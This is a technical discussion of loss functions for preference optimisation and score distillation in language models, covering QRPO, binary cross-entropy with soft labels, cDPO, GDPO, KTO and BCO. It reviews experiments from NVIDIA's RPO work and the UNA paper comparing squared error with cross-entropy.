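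### Use in a larger model

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open multilingual models, tested QRPO against DPO at a larger scale. It used ten reference responses per prompt, both as training data and to estimate quantiles. The two methods gave similar results for the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better for the 70-billion-parameter one. The developers adopted a version of QRPO that normalises for response length.

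### What ranks leave out

Quantile rewards preserve the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. In the running example, half of the reference policy's responses are A and half are B, so A has a quantile reward of 0.5 and B has 1. These values are not uniformly distributed, so the formula for $Z_q$ does not apply. For scores with fewer than about ten possible values, such as a judge's grades from 1 to 5, Matrenok and colleagues derived but did not test a variant that estimates how often each score occurs and computes $Z$ from these frequencies.

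In the example, this variant gives $Z = 5.05$ and a probability of 0.731 for B. Scores of 0.79 and 0.80 would give the same 0.731, although the optimal policy for those scores would give B only 0.505. When a prompt's responses are almost equally good, QRPO still separates them as strongly as if they differed widely, so small scoring errors can decide which ones gain probability. Ranks are still a reasonable choice when only the order of the scores is reliable, and they make $\beta$ comparable between scorers with different units.

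A further transformation can change the spacing of the ranks. For a function $f$ applied to the quantile reward, the partition function becomes

$$\tilde Z = \int_0^1 e^{f(t)/\beta}\, dt,$$

which a computer can evaluate numerically once for each $\beta$, as long as it is finite. Choosing $f(t) = \log t$, for example, gives $\tilde Z = \beta/(\beta+1)$ and makes best-of-$N$ sampling the exact optimum, though in preliminary experiments it did slightly worse than the plain quantile. Because the same $f$ applies to every prompt, no choice of $f$ can restore the information that one prompt's responses were close and another's were far apart.

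Ranks also become less informative as the policy improves. With ten reference samples, every response that beats all ten has a quantile reward of 1, whether it is slightly better or much better. This happens from the start if the training responses come from a much stronger model.

Matrenok and colleagues suggest replacing the reference policy with the trained policy and repeating the process. They show that $N$ rounds at one value of $\beta$ have the same optimal policy as a single round at $\beta/N$. This assumes the scores stay fixed, but QRPO would recompute the quantiles against each new reference policy. A response in the top tenth in the first round might be average in the second, so repeated rounds of QRPO do not have the same optimum as one round with a smaller $\beta$.

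## Binary cross-entropy and the scores it accepts

Squared error on implicit rewards works with any finite score, such as 0.8, 4 or −12. Binary cross-entropy (BCE), the usual loss for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, treats its target as a probability, so a developer can directly use only scores from 0 to 1. Treating scores as probabilities can also change what the policy learns from them.

### The loss and its gradient

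BCE compares a target $y$ with a predicted probability $\sigma(z)$, where the *logit* $z$ can be any real number:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(z, y) = -y \log \sigma(z) - (1-y) \log\left(1 - \sigma(z)\right).$$

In score distillation, the logit is an implicit reward or the difference between two of them. Because $\log \sigma(z) - \log(1 - \sigma(z)) = z$, the loss simplifies to $\log(1 + e^z) - yz$. Its slope is

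$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}}{\partial z} = \sigma(z) - y.$$

Training therefore raises the logit when the prediction is below the target and lowers it when the prediction is above. Since $\sigma(z)$ always lies strictly between 0 and 1, the result depends on where the target falls:

| Target $y$ | Slope | Best logit | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always negative | Infinite | Approaches 0 |
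| 0.8 | Zero when $\sigma(z) = 0.8$ | 1.386 | 0.500 |
| 4 | Always between −4 and −3 | None | Falls without limit |

With a hard label, binary cross-entropy (BCE) keeps falling as the logit moves toward infinity (for a label of 1) or minus infinity (for a label of 0), but it never reaches zero. DPO is BCE with the implicit reward difference as the logit and a label of 1, so with a single preference label, no finite reward difference minimizes the loss.

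With a soft label, the loss reaches its minimum at a finite value, $z = \log\frac{y}{1-y}$. This is the logit function, $\text{logit}(y)$, the inverse of the sigmoid. For $y = 0.8$, the lowest loss is the label's entropy, $-0.8 \log 0.8 - 0.2 \log 0.2 = 0.500$, so a training loss that levels off near 0.5 on such labels is a sign of success. Subtracting the entropy leaves the KL divergence from the target distribution to the predicted one, which is zero at the optimum.

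With a target of 4, the loss has no minimum. It is 0.69 at $z = 0$, −2.69 at $z = 1$ and −30 at $z = 10$, and each further unit lowers it by at least 3. With a target of −0.1, the loss falls without limit as $z$ decreases. The formula still returns ordinary numbers, so the mistake may not raise an error. But BCE can't be negative when its targets lie between 0 and 1, so a negative training loss suggests that someone forgot to rescale the scores.

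### Does a non-binary score rule out BCE?

*UNA* uses either MSE or BCE for thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, but only MSE for scores from a reward model or judge. Its stated reason is that these scores "are not binary". This is a valid reason for raw scores outside the range from 0 to 1, such as grades from 1 to 5 or the outputs of a Bradley–Terry reward model, and for losses defined only for class labels. It isn't valid for BCE with scores between 0 and 1, because BCE has a finite optimum for every target strictly inside that range.

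Their own squared error has the same optimum. The derivation of UNA matches the implicit reward to the score itself, but the experiments apply a sigmoid to the implicit reward first. For a score $s$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sig-MSE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y)) - s\big)^2\right].$$

On a single response, this loss is zero when $\hat r_\theta = \text{logit}(s)$, which is also where soft-label BCE is lowest. So if a score of 0.8 is a suitable target for one loss, it is suitable for the other.

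In the running example, squared error after a sigmoid and BCE would both be minimized by an implicit reward of 1.386 for B and −1.386 for A. No policy can produce both rewards, because neither loss includes the per-prompt constant. With equal weight on the two responses, squared error gives B a probability of 0.972 and BCE gives it 0.971, so the choice between them hardly matters here. Both probabilities are well above the optimal 0.769.

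The losses differ more when a prediction is badly wrong. The slope of squared error after a sigmoid has an extra factor from the sigmoid's own slope:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\left(\sigma(z) - y\right)^2 = 2\left(\sigma(z) - y\right)\sigma(z)\left(1 - \sigma(z)\right).$$

For a target of 0.8, the slopes are:

| Predicted $\sigma(z)$ | BCE | Squared error after a sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.790 | −0.016 |
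| 0.2 | −0.600 | −0.192 |
| 0.5 | −0.300 | −0.150 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.190 | 0.004 |

When the prediction is 0.01 and the target is much higher, BCE pushes the policy hard towards the target, while squared error after a sigmoid barely moves it. This makes the squared loss less sensitive to wrong scores, but it can also leave real mistakes uncorrected. For a hard label of 1, the squared loss equals $1/(1+e^z)^2$, where $z$ is the logit. Tang and colleagues list this as the Savage loss and describe it as robust to outliers. Their table of convex losses includes it, but it is not convex when $\sigma(z)$ is below one third, where its slope weakens as the error grows.

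A small $\beta$ makes these extremes rare. Wang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.03$ for scores, so the log-probability of a response would have to fall by about 150 before its predicted score reached 0.01. Early in training, when $\sigma(z)$ is close to 0.5, the slopes of the two losses differ only by a factor of about two, and changing the learning rate can offset much of that difference.

Applying a sigmoid before squared error also removes the main advantage of plain squared error, its ability to use scores of any size. $\sigma(z)$ cannot reach a target of 4, so the loss pushes the prediction towards 1, as it would for a hard label of 1. The loss stays positive, so the problem is not visible as a negative loss, as it can be with BCE.

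### When a score is not a probability

A better reason to be careful with BCE is that a score between 0 and 1, such as a rescaled grade, may not be a probability. BCE still treats a score of 0.8 as a probability and converts it into log-odds of 1.386.

To see the cost without the problem of the missing constant, suppose that a developer matches the implicit reward difference to the difference between the logits of the two scores. For the running example this is

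$$\text{logit}(0.8) - \text{logit}(0.2) = 1.386 - (-1.386) = 2.773.$$

At $\beta = 0.5$, B's log-odds relative to A are $2.773/0.5 = 5.545$, which gives B a probability of 0.996 instead of the intended 0.769. The policy therefore writes A once in 257 attempts, although the grader thought A was a poor but usable answer.

The logit function stretches every gap between scores, and it stretches gaps near 0 and 1 the most. Its slope at $y$ is $1/(y(1-y))$, which is never less than 4. Reading scores as probabilities therefore has at least as strong an effect as dividing $\beta$ by four. The next table shows this at $\beta = 0.5$, with equal reference probabilities:

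| Scores | Score gap | Logit gap | Better response, from scores | Better response, from logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.505 | 0.520 |
| 0.98, 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.803 |
| 0.20, 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.77 | 0.769 | 0.996 |

Changing $\beta$ can't undo this, because the amount of stretching depends on the scores. The first two rows have the same score gap, but the logit gap is more than 17 times as large in the second row.

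A judge's top grade is even more of a problem because rescaling turns it into a target of exactly 1, a hard label whose optimal logit is infinite. A developer can cap the rescaled scores below 1, but the optimal logit then depends heavily on the cap. A cap of 0.99 gives a logit of 4.6, and a cap of 0.999 gives 6.9.

Even if a judge's $p(\text{yes})$ is perfectly calibrated, so that it equals the chance that a solution is correct, its logit may not be the right reward for the policy. Matching implicit rewards to $\text{logit}(p)$ optimises the average log-odds of being correct, minus the KL penalty. In log-odds, an improvement from 0.98 to 0.99 counts about as much as one from 0.50 to 0.67. A developer who wants as many correct solutions as possible should use $p$ itself as the reward, with squared error or a loss on pairs.

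### Soft-label DPO

Pairs offer a way to use BCE without treating either score as a probability. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between B's and A's scores into a probability that B wins:

$$\hat p = \sigma(0.8 - 0.2) = \sigma(0.6) = 0.646.$$

This becomes the target, and the logit is the implicit reward difference, $g = \hat r_\theta(x,B) - \hat r_\theta(x,A)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\hat p \log \sigma(g) - (1 - \hat p) \log \sigma(-g).$$

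The loss is lowest when $\sigma(g) = 0.646$, so $g = 0.6$, the difference that gives B its optimal probability of 0.769. The logit function undoes the sigmoid for any finite scores, so the optimum is correct even when the scores lie outside the range from 0 to 1. The raw grades 1.8 and 4.2 give a target of $\sigma(2.4) = 0.917$ and an implicit reward difference of 2.4, which is also the target for squared error.

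*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls this loss conservative DPO, or cDPO, and notes that earlier methods computed $\hat p$ from a reward model's scores. Mitchell introduced cDPO in 2023 to deal with mislabelled pairs. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, every preferred response gets a target of 0.9, which keeps the implicit reward difference finite, at 2.20. Like IPO's target, this one is the same for every pair, so it contains no information about how much better each winner was. Distilling scores requires a separate $\hat p$ for each pair.

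The soft labels in this paper came from PaLM 2-L, a Google model that judged each pair in both orders. On popular preference datasets, most of the labels were between 0.95 and 1. Soft labels this close to 1 offer little protection from extreme targets. A label of 0.95 sets a target difference of 2.94, which at $\beta = 0.5$ would give the better response a probability of 0.997 if the reference probabilities were equal. To obtain many moderate labels, the researchers had to construct new, more closely matched pairs.

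*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of loss as separate from the choice of scores. Its method, RPO, matches implicit and explicit reward differences by minimizing either half the squared error between them or the KL divergence between the win probabilities they imply. The KL divergence equals soft-label BCE minus the label's entropy. In this framework, DPO is the case where the explicit difference is infinite, and cDPO with a label of $c$ is the case where it is $\text{logit}(c)$.

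NVIDIA's first version of RPO, from 2024, used the KL distance with reward-model scores. This shows that cross-entropy can be used with non-binary scores, at least for pairs. In *UNA*, Wang and colleagues cite that work as close to their own.

Sun and colleagues also extend the KL distance to more than two responses. They apply a softmax, which exponentiates each value and divides by the total, to the explicit rewards and to the implicit rewards, then compare the two distributions. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become target shares of 0.240, 0.324 and 0.437. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change a softmax, so the partition function cancels, as it does for pairs. At the optimum, each implicit reward equals its score minus a shared constant.

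#### How it differs from squared error

Soft-label BCE and squared error on the score difference have the same optimum when the policy can fit every pair, but they weight pairs differently. At the start of training, the squared-error slope is ten times as large for a score gap of 6 as for a gap of 0.6. The BCE slope is only 3.4 times as large, because it never exceeds 1 in magnitude. A few extreme scores are therefore less likely to dominate a batch under BCE.

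BCE fits wide gaps less precisely than squared error does. Suppose the target difference is 6 and the policy has reached 4. Squared error still has a slope of −4, but BCE has a slope of only −0.016, because differences of 4 and 6 correspond to nearly equal win probabilities of 98.2 and 99.8 per cent. A policy that can't fit every pair will tend to miss wide gaps under BCE and narrow ones under squared error.

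Noisy scores also affect the two losses differently. Suppose a judge scores B 4.2 above A on half of its calls and 3 below A on the other half. Training with squared error fits the average difference, 0.6. If the developer converts each call's scores to a win probability, the targets are 0.985 and 0.047. BCE fits their average, 0.516, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.07. Averaging the judge's scores before applying the sigmoid avoids this shrinkage. Whether the shrinkage is harmful depends on the aim, since scores this inconsistent may not deserve much trust.

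#### The objection to soft labels near one half

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* argues that cDPO makes unnecessary updates when $\hat p$ is near 0.5, because the loss forces the likelihoods of two equally good responses to be balanced. More exactly, it forces the policy to keep the reference's likelihood ratio between them. At the start of training the ratio is already correct and the slope is zero. An update occurs only if learning from other pairs has changed the ratio, and the KL-regularised objective then requires changing it back.

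The paper's alternative, GDPO, multiplies the implicit reward difference by $2\hat p - 1$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left((2\hat p - 1)\, g\right).$$

A label of 0.5 now has no effect, and a label of 0.646 has a multiplier of 0.29. But for any label above 0.5, the loss keeps falling as $g$ grows, so the optimum is infinite again. The soft label acts only as a weight on a hard label. GDPO learns more slowly from close pairs but does not match their scores, so it is not score distillation. It did produce better answers than cDPO in the paper's own tests.

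The paper explains this with a toy problem in which a policy chooses among 100 actions. The reward rises steadily from the first action to the last, and the training data cluster around the 20th and 70th actions. Soft labels recover the preference probabilities accurately, but the resulting policy gives its highest probability to a low-reward action because that action was common in the data.

This is a fair warning about how people use the trained model, but a less convincing criticism of BCE. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to a reference, and here the reference favours a low-reward action. Squared error on the true score differences would have the same optimum. A smaller $\beta$ would move the policy further towards high rewards without discarding the information in the labels.

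### Losses that need a category

Standard DPO requires a winner in each pair, and its formula has no term for the margin between the two responses. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* that some preferred responses are only slightly better than the alternative, while others are much better, for instance because one response is harmful or toxic.

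KTO needs each response to be good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In this report's notation, let

$$u = \hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0,$$

where $z_0$ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference. The loss is $\lambda_D(1 - \sigma(u))$ for a desirable response and $\lambda_U\, \sigma(u)$ for an undesirable one, up to a constant. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the importance of each category.

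To estimate $z_0$ with little compute, Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt. They average the log-ratio between policy and reference over these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero. They use this estimate for every example in the batch and treat it as a constant when computing the gradient.

KTO resembles BCE but has no logarithm outside the sigmoid, and this prevents it from using soft labels in the same way. Suppose that a response is desirable with probability $y$ and both weights are 1. The average loss is

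$$y\left(1 - \sigma(u)\right) + (1-y)\,\sigma(u) = y + (1 - 2y)\,\sigma(u).$$

This is linear in $\sigma(u)$, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. A soft label therefore changes the slope of KTO's loss but not the value that training pushes $\sigma(u)$ towards. With $y = 0.8$, training pushes $\sigma(u)$ towards 1, as it would with $y = 1$, but with 0.6 times the slope.

This fits the advice of Ethayarajh and colleagues, who suggest choosing a score threshold, labelling responses above it desirable and those below it undesirable, and giving more weight to extreme scores. They leave to future work the design of a loss that uses scores directly. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), which adapts KTO to programming, still defines its overall label as either 0 or 1.

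Ethayarajh and colleagues think KTO handles disagreement between annotators better than DPO does. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators prefer $y_a$ to $y_b$, but the reference policy makes $y_b$ three times as likely. At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal DPO policy multiplies the odds of $y_a$ by $(0.6/0.4)^2 = 2.25$, which still leaves $y_b$ more likely. A KTO update keeps raising the relative likelihood of the majority's choice. Whether DPO's result is a fault depends on how much the reference policy should count. A narrow majority overcomes a strong reference only if $\beta$ is small enough, which is how the KL penalty is supposed to work.

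The slope of the KTO loss also vanishes when $u$ is very positive or very negative, as it does for squared error after a sigmoid. A response labelled desirable therefore has little effect on training if its implicit reward is very negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this helps when the label is wrong, but acknowledge that the policy can also learn little from difficult, important examples.

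#### Binary classifier optimisation

Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) uses ordinary BCE on single responses. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the implicit reward as the logit, with a label of 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. They prove that this loss is always higher than the DPO loss on the same pairs. The proof multiplies out two terms:

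$$\left(1 + e^{-\hat r_w}\right)\left(1 + e^{\hat r_l}\right) = 1 + e^{-(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)} + e^{-\hat r_w} + e^{\hat r_l}.$$

The BCE loss on the preferred and rejected responses together is the logarithm of the left side, and the DPO loss is the logarithm of the first two terms on the right. The remaining terms are positive, so the BCE loss is larger. Before training, for example, the BCE loss is 1.386 and the DPO loss is 0.693.

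Pushing BCE towards zero therefore also pushes the DPO loss towards zero. The DPO loss reaches zero only at an infinite difference, so BCO has the same problem with hard labels as DPO. The theorem does not show that the two methods produce the same policy when training stops earlier.

Jung and colleagues subtract a shift $\delta$ from every implicit reward to tighten the bound. They set $\delta$ halfway between the average implicit rewards of thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, and update it as a moving average. $\delta$ partly replaces the missing constant, but it has the same value for all prompts.

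The proof assumes that good and bad responses come from the same prompts, but in real use they often don't. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up clicks will be for writing and most thumbs-down clicks for code. The policy could then learn to avoid code instead of writing it better. Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to estimate how likely each prompt is to come from the thumbs-up set, then use those estimates to give more weight to thumbs-down examples whose prompts resemble the ones in that set.

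BCO requires categories only because Jung and colleagues define its labels that way; the loss itself would also accept soft labels. Replacing a label of 1 with 0.8 gives soft-label BCE on a single response, which has a finite optimum. The score would then have to be a probability, with the consequences described above. DPO can be relaxed similarly to give cDPO, but KTO would need a different loss.

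### What a threshold discards

A threshold turns scores into categories that KTO or BCO can use. In one set of experiments, Jung and colleagues counted an UltraFeedback helpfulness rating of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. A response rated 4 then has the same label as one rated 1, so the policy learns to avoid both, even though the first was nearly good enough.

With a threshold of 0.5, these pairs of scores produce the following labels:

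| Scores, A and B | Labels | What the labels lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.80 | Bad, good | The size of the gap |
| 0.49, 0.51 | Bad, good | That the responses are almost equal |
| 0.51, 0.99 | Good, good | Which response is better |
| 0.01, 0.49 | Bad, bad | Which response is better |

When scores are thresholded into binary labels, small scoring errors near the threshold can reverse a label, while large differences between scores on the same side have no effect. Thresholding also replaces a finite target logit with an infinite one, so the strength of the final preference depends on when training stops instead of on the scores.

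The threshold also determines the ratio of desirable to undesirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting KTO's weights so that the total weight on desirable examples is between 1 and 1.5 times the total on undesirable ones. If a strict threshold leaves one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, each desirable example should count 10 to 15 times as much as an undesirable one. Changing the threshold therefore means adjusting the weights again.

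Labelling the preferred response in each pair as good and the other as bad avoids choosing a threshold, but it can mislabel responses. If two excellent responses score 0.79 and 0.80, the first is labelled bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this conversion in their experiments and describe it as naive.

If a developer's software accepts only hard labels, random labels are a better option. BCE is linear in its target, so drawing a label of 1 with probability $\hat p$, and 0 otherwise, gives the soft-label loss on average. In the running example, DPO would train on B as the winner in 64.6 per cent of draws and on A in the rest. The software must draw a new label each time a pair appears. If it draws once and stores the result, the policy can fit that single label ever more closely, and the target is infinite again.

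## What experiments comparing the two losses show

Squared error and soft-label binary cross-entropy (BCE) have the same optimum when fit to score differences. But training stops before the policy reaches it, and no policy fits every pair exactly. The trained policy therefore depends on which pairs get the largest gradients under each loss.

### How hard each loss pushes

Let $m$ be the implicit reward difference between two responses and $d$ the difference between their scores. The slopes with respect to $m$ are

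$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m}\,\tfrac{1}{2}(m-d)^2 = m - d, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial m}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = \sigma(m) - \sigma(d).$$

To update the network's weights, training multiplies the slope by $\beta$ and by the gradient of the log-probability difference between the two responses. Both losses share this factor, so they differ only in the slope. At the start of training, when $m = 0$, the slopes have these sizes:

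| Score difference $d$ | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.146 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.4997 |

Under squared error, a pair with a score difference of 8 produces a slope 13 times as large as a pair with a difference of 0.6, but under cross-entropy the slope is only 3.4 times as large. In a batch with one pair at 8 and 19 at 0.6, the wide pair supplies 41 per cent of the total slope under squared error and 15 per cent under cross-entropy. Cross-entropy therefore reduces the effect of the error if the 8 is a scoring mistake, but makes less use of the most informative pair in the batch if the 8 is correct.

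The scale of the scores determines how much the losses differ. When $m$ and $d$ are both close to zero, $\sigma(m) - \sigma(d)$ is approximately $(m-d)/4$, so cross-entropy behaves like squared error with a quarter of the learning rate. When the score differences are large, nearly every soft label is close to 0 or 1, and cross-entropy behaves like DPO. For example, a score difference of 0.1 gives a soft label of 0.525, but multiplying the scores by 100 raises the label to 0.99995.

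A constant factor such as the quarter often has little effect in practice, because Adam, a common optimiser, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. This cancels most of the factor, but not the difference in how the losses weight pairs within a batch.

### NVIDIA's controlled comparison

Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a framework from Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA, lets researchers change the loss while keeping the scores and responses the same. It compares $m$ with $\eta d$, where the multiplier $\eta$ sets the scale of the scores. The loss is either half the squared error or the KL divergence between win probabilities, which is called a Bernoulli KL because a comparison has two outcomes.

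The KL version has the same gradients as soft-label BCE, because the two losses differ only by the label's entropy, which does not depend on the policy. In the running example with $\eta = 1$, BCE falls from 0.693 to 0.650 during training, while the KL divergence falls from 0.043 to 0.

Sun and colleagues used one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, both to provide the training scores and to evaluate the results. They treated it as the "ground-truth judge", so the experiment measured how well each method optimised the scores it received. Many other comparisons of alignment methods train on one source of preferences and evaluate on a benchmark that rewards something else. Sun and colleagues also tried MT-Bench, a popular chat benchmark, but its results fluctuated too much during training to show a trend that was clear in the reward model's scores.

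The reference policies were Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 example answers. Each policy then generated several responses to each of 120,000 new prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and another response, chosen at random, became the rejected one.

The table shows how often the reward model scored a trained policy's answer above the reference policy's on held-out prompts from the same source. The 8B results are averages of three runs with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Each 70B result comes from one run.

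| Method | Responses per prompt | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed data | 2 | 70.5 ± 1.2% | 81.7% |
| SimPO, fixed data | 2 | 71.6 ± 1.1% | 79.6% |
| KTO, fixed data | 2 | 65.8 ± 3.0% | 68.9% |
| Cross-entropy, fixed data | 2 | 69.1 ± 1.5% | 78.7% |
| Squared error, fixed data | 2 | 63.3 ± 1.3% | 72.1% |
| Cross-entropy, fixed data | 4 | 70.2 ± 1.5% | 77.1% |
| Squared error, fixed data | 4 | 60.1 ± 0.3% | 76.1% |
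| Cross-entropy, online | 4 | 78.6 ± 0.1% | 85.7% |
| Squared error, online | 4 | 77.9 ± 0.5% | 78.5% |
| Cross-entropy, online, learnt reward model | 4 | 57.3 ± 1.6% | 52.9% |
| Squared error, online, learnt reward model | 4 | 57.3 ± 1.2% | 52.6% |

For squared error, Sun and colleagues subtracted the average of the other responses' rewards from each response's reward, which removes the partition function. With two responses, the result is the pairwise loss. With four responses, it is equivalent to a known reinforcement learning method if training is online, meaning that the policy keeps generating new responses for the reward model to score.

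#### Results on fixed data

With two responses per prompt, cross-entropy beat squared error by 5.8 points at 8B and 6.6 points at 70B. On AlpacaEval prompts, which differ from the training prompts, cross-entropy led by 10 points at 8B (72.8 against 62.8 per cent). Using four responses instead of two made no consistent difference with either loss.

This is the most direct evidence that the loss matters when the scores stay the same. However, the two losses were not aiming for the same policy. Multiplying the scores by $\eta$ has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by $\eta$, so the ratio $\beta/\eta$ acts as the effective penalty. Sun and colleagues searched these ranges:

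| Loss, fixed data | $\beta$ | $\eta$ | Effective penalty $\beta/\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 to 100 | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Squared error | 0.003 to 0.1 | 1 | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The search range for cross-entropy extended to a penalty 300 times weaker than the weakest one for squared error. A weaker penalty lets a policy move further towards high scores, which were also the experiment's measure of success. Both losses also used the same learning rate, although the best rate for one may not suit the other. Part of the gap may therefore come from the hyperparameter search rather than the loss itself.

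DPO also did about as well as cross-entropy at 8B and slightly better at 70B, although it used only the label for which response won. The sizes of the scores had no visible benefit, even though the same reward model did both the scoring and the evaluation. One possible explanation is that each pair matched the best of several responses with a random one, so there was usually a clear winner. Another is that a large $\eta$ makes soft labels nearly hard, which makes cross-entropy training almost the same as DPO.

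#### Online results

Online training improved results with both losses at both model sizes. At 70B, cross-entropy led squared error by 7.2 points, but several squared-error runs crashed partway through, while all the cross-entropy runs remained stable. Sun and colleagues evaluated the best checkpoint from each method, so the runs that crashed had less time to produce a better one.

The 70B online experiments searched effective penalties from 0.0001 to 0.001 for cross-entropy and from 0.001 to 0.03 for squared error, so the ranges overlapped only at 0.001. In the plotted runs, cross-entropy gained reward faster than squared error and drifted from the reference policy more slowly, even though a weaker penalty should allow more drift. So the penalty alone does not explain why cross-entropy did better here.

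Cross-entropy's bounded gradients are a more plausible reason. With four responses, the gradient for each response is the difference between its softmax share under the implicit rewards and its share under the scores, so it always lies between −1 and 1. The squared-error gradient has no limit and can grow as the policy moves away from its targets.

For 8B models, cross-entropy's lead shrank to 0.7 points on the usual test prompts and 3.1 points on AlpacaEval prompts. At this size, the researchers also tuned the learning rate and tried penalties as low as 0.0001. The smaller gap is consistent with squared error needing more careful tuning to reach a similar result.

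#### When the reward model is learnt

In most applications, the true evaluator is a group of people who cannot be consulted at every training step. To simulate this, Sun and colleagues hid the ground-truth judge during training and kept only its preference labels. They trained a new reward model on those labels, used it to score responses online, and evaluated the policy with the original judge.

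Most of the gains disappeared. If 50 per cent counts as no improvement, cross-entropy kept about a quarter of its earlier gain at 8B (57.3 against 78.6 per cent) and 8 per cent of it at 70B (52.9 against 85.7 per cent). During training, the policy overoptimised the learnt reward model, whose scores kept rising while the original judge's scores fell.

With the learnt reward model, the choice of loss made at most 0.3 points of difference. DPO trained directly on the same labels did far better than either loss, winning 70.5 per cent of comparisons at 8B and 81.7 per cent at 70B. The reward models were simple, trained for one epoch from the reference policy, and a better training method might have preserved more of the gain. Even so, replacing the scorer lowered the win rate by between 20 and 33 points, compared with about six for changing the loss on fixed pairs.

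#### Repeated rounds

Sun and colleagues also ran three rounds of training, using the policy from each round as the next reference. The results on the usual test prompts were:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 8B, new fixed data each round | 68.0% | 76.1% | 83.0% |
| Cross-entropy, 70B, new fixed data each round | 75.9% | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| Cross-entropy, 70B, online | 85.7% | 88.3% | 90.1% |

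By the third round, the methods that used fixed data within each round had caught up with online training on these prompts. Repeating the rounds raised scores by about twice the gap between the losses. Later rounds also used additional prompts, and resetting the reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from fresh responses. These scores again come from the model that supplied the training signal, and people may not prefer the resulting answers by the same margin.

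### What UNA's experiments compare

The results in *UNA* seem to favour squared error instead. Using the human ratings in HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that training with squared error on scores beat training with BCE on yes-or-no labels for all four models they tried. The squared-error target was the normalised weighted sum of three ratings, while the BCE label was 1 for the preferred response in each pair and 0 for the rejected one.

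They tested each policy on seven benchmarks covering truthfulness, following instructions, common sense, science, general knowledge and mathematics. The table gives the average over the seven:

| Starting model | Untrained | DPO | KTO | BCE, binary labels | MSE, scores | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.9 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 | 47.6 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
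| Gemma 3 4B | 44.3 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.5 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 61.4 | 63.4 |

Most of the advantage of squared error came from two benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions, Qwen scored 64.4 with squared error and 52.1 with BCE. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, it scored 53.5 with squared error and 39.6 with BCE. Differences on the common-sense tests were usually small.

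AlpacaEval, which tests written answers instead of mostly multiple choice, gave the same order for the two models reported. After an adjustment for length, the win rates were:

| Starting model | Untrained | DPO | KTO | BCE, binary labels | MSE, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.3% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.9% |

#### The loss and the labels changed together

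The BCE runs had less informative targets, so these results cannot show that squared error is the better loss. Comparing the losses would require training BCE on the normalised scores or squared error on the binary labels. Wang and colleagues did neither, because they believed BCE could not use scores. Sun and colleagues used the same scores for both losses and found that BCE did better than squared error on pairs.

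The training settings also differed. The squared-error runs used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, six times the rate for BCE, DPO and KTO, and $\beta$ was 0.03 for squared error and 0.01 for BCE. Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method, so the different values don't by themselves make the comparison unfair. But DPO, KTO and BCE barely changed some models' scores. On Gemma, their averages were all within 0.4 points of the untrained model's. These methods may have needed a higher learning rate or longer training, in which case the table partly compares trained policies with nearly untrained ones.

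Squared error has a smaller slope than cross-entropy after a sigmoid, and a soft target close to 0.5 reduces that slope further. This might explain a higher learning rate, but with Adam, a uniformly smaller slope would not by itself call for one six times as high.

The table is also limited as evidence about distillation because the offline runs used human scores. Wang and colleagues present the method as a way to learn from reward models and judges, but these runs tested neither. HelpSteer2 averages the ratings of several people, and a judge's grades could have consistent biases that those averages lack.

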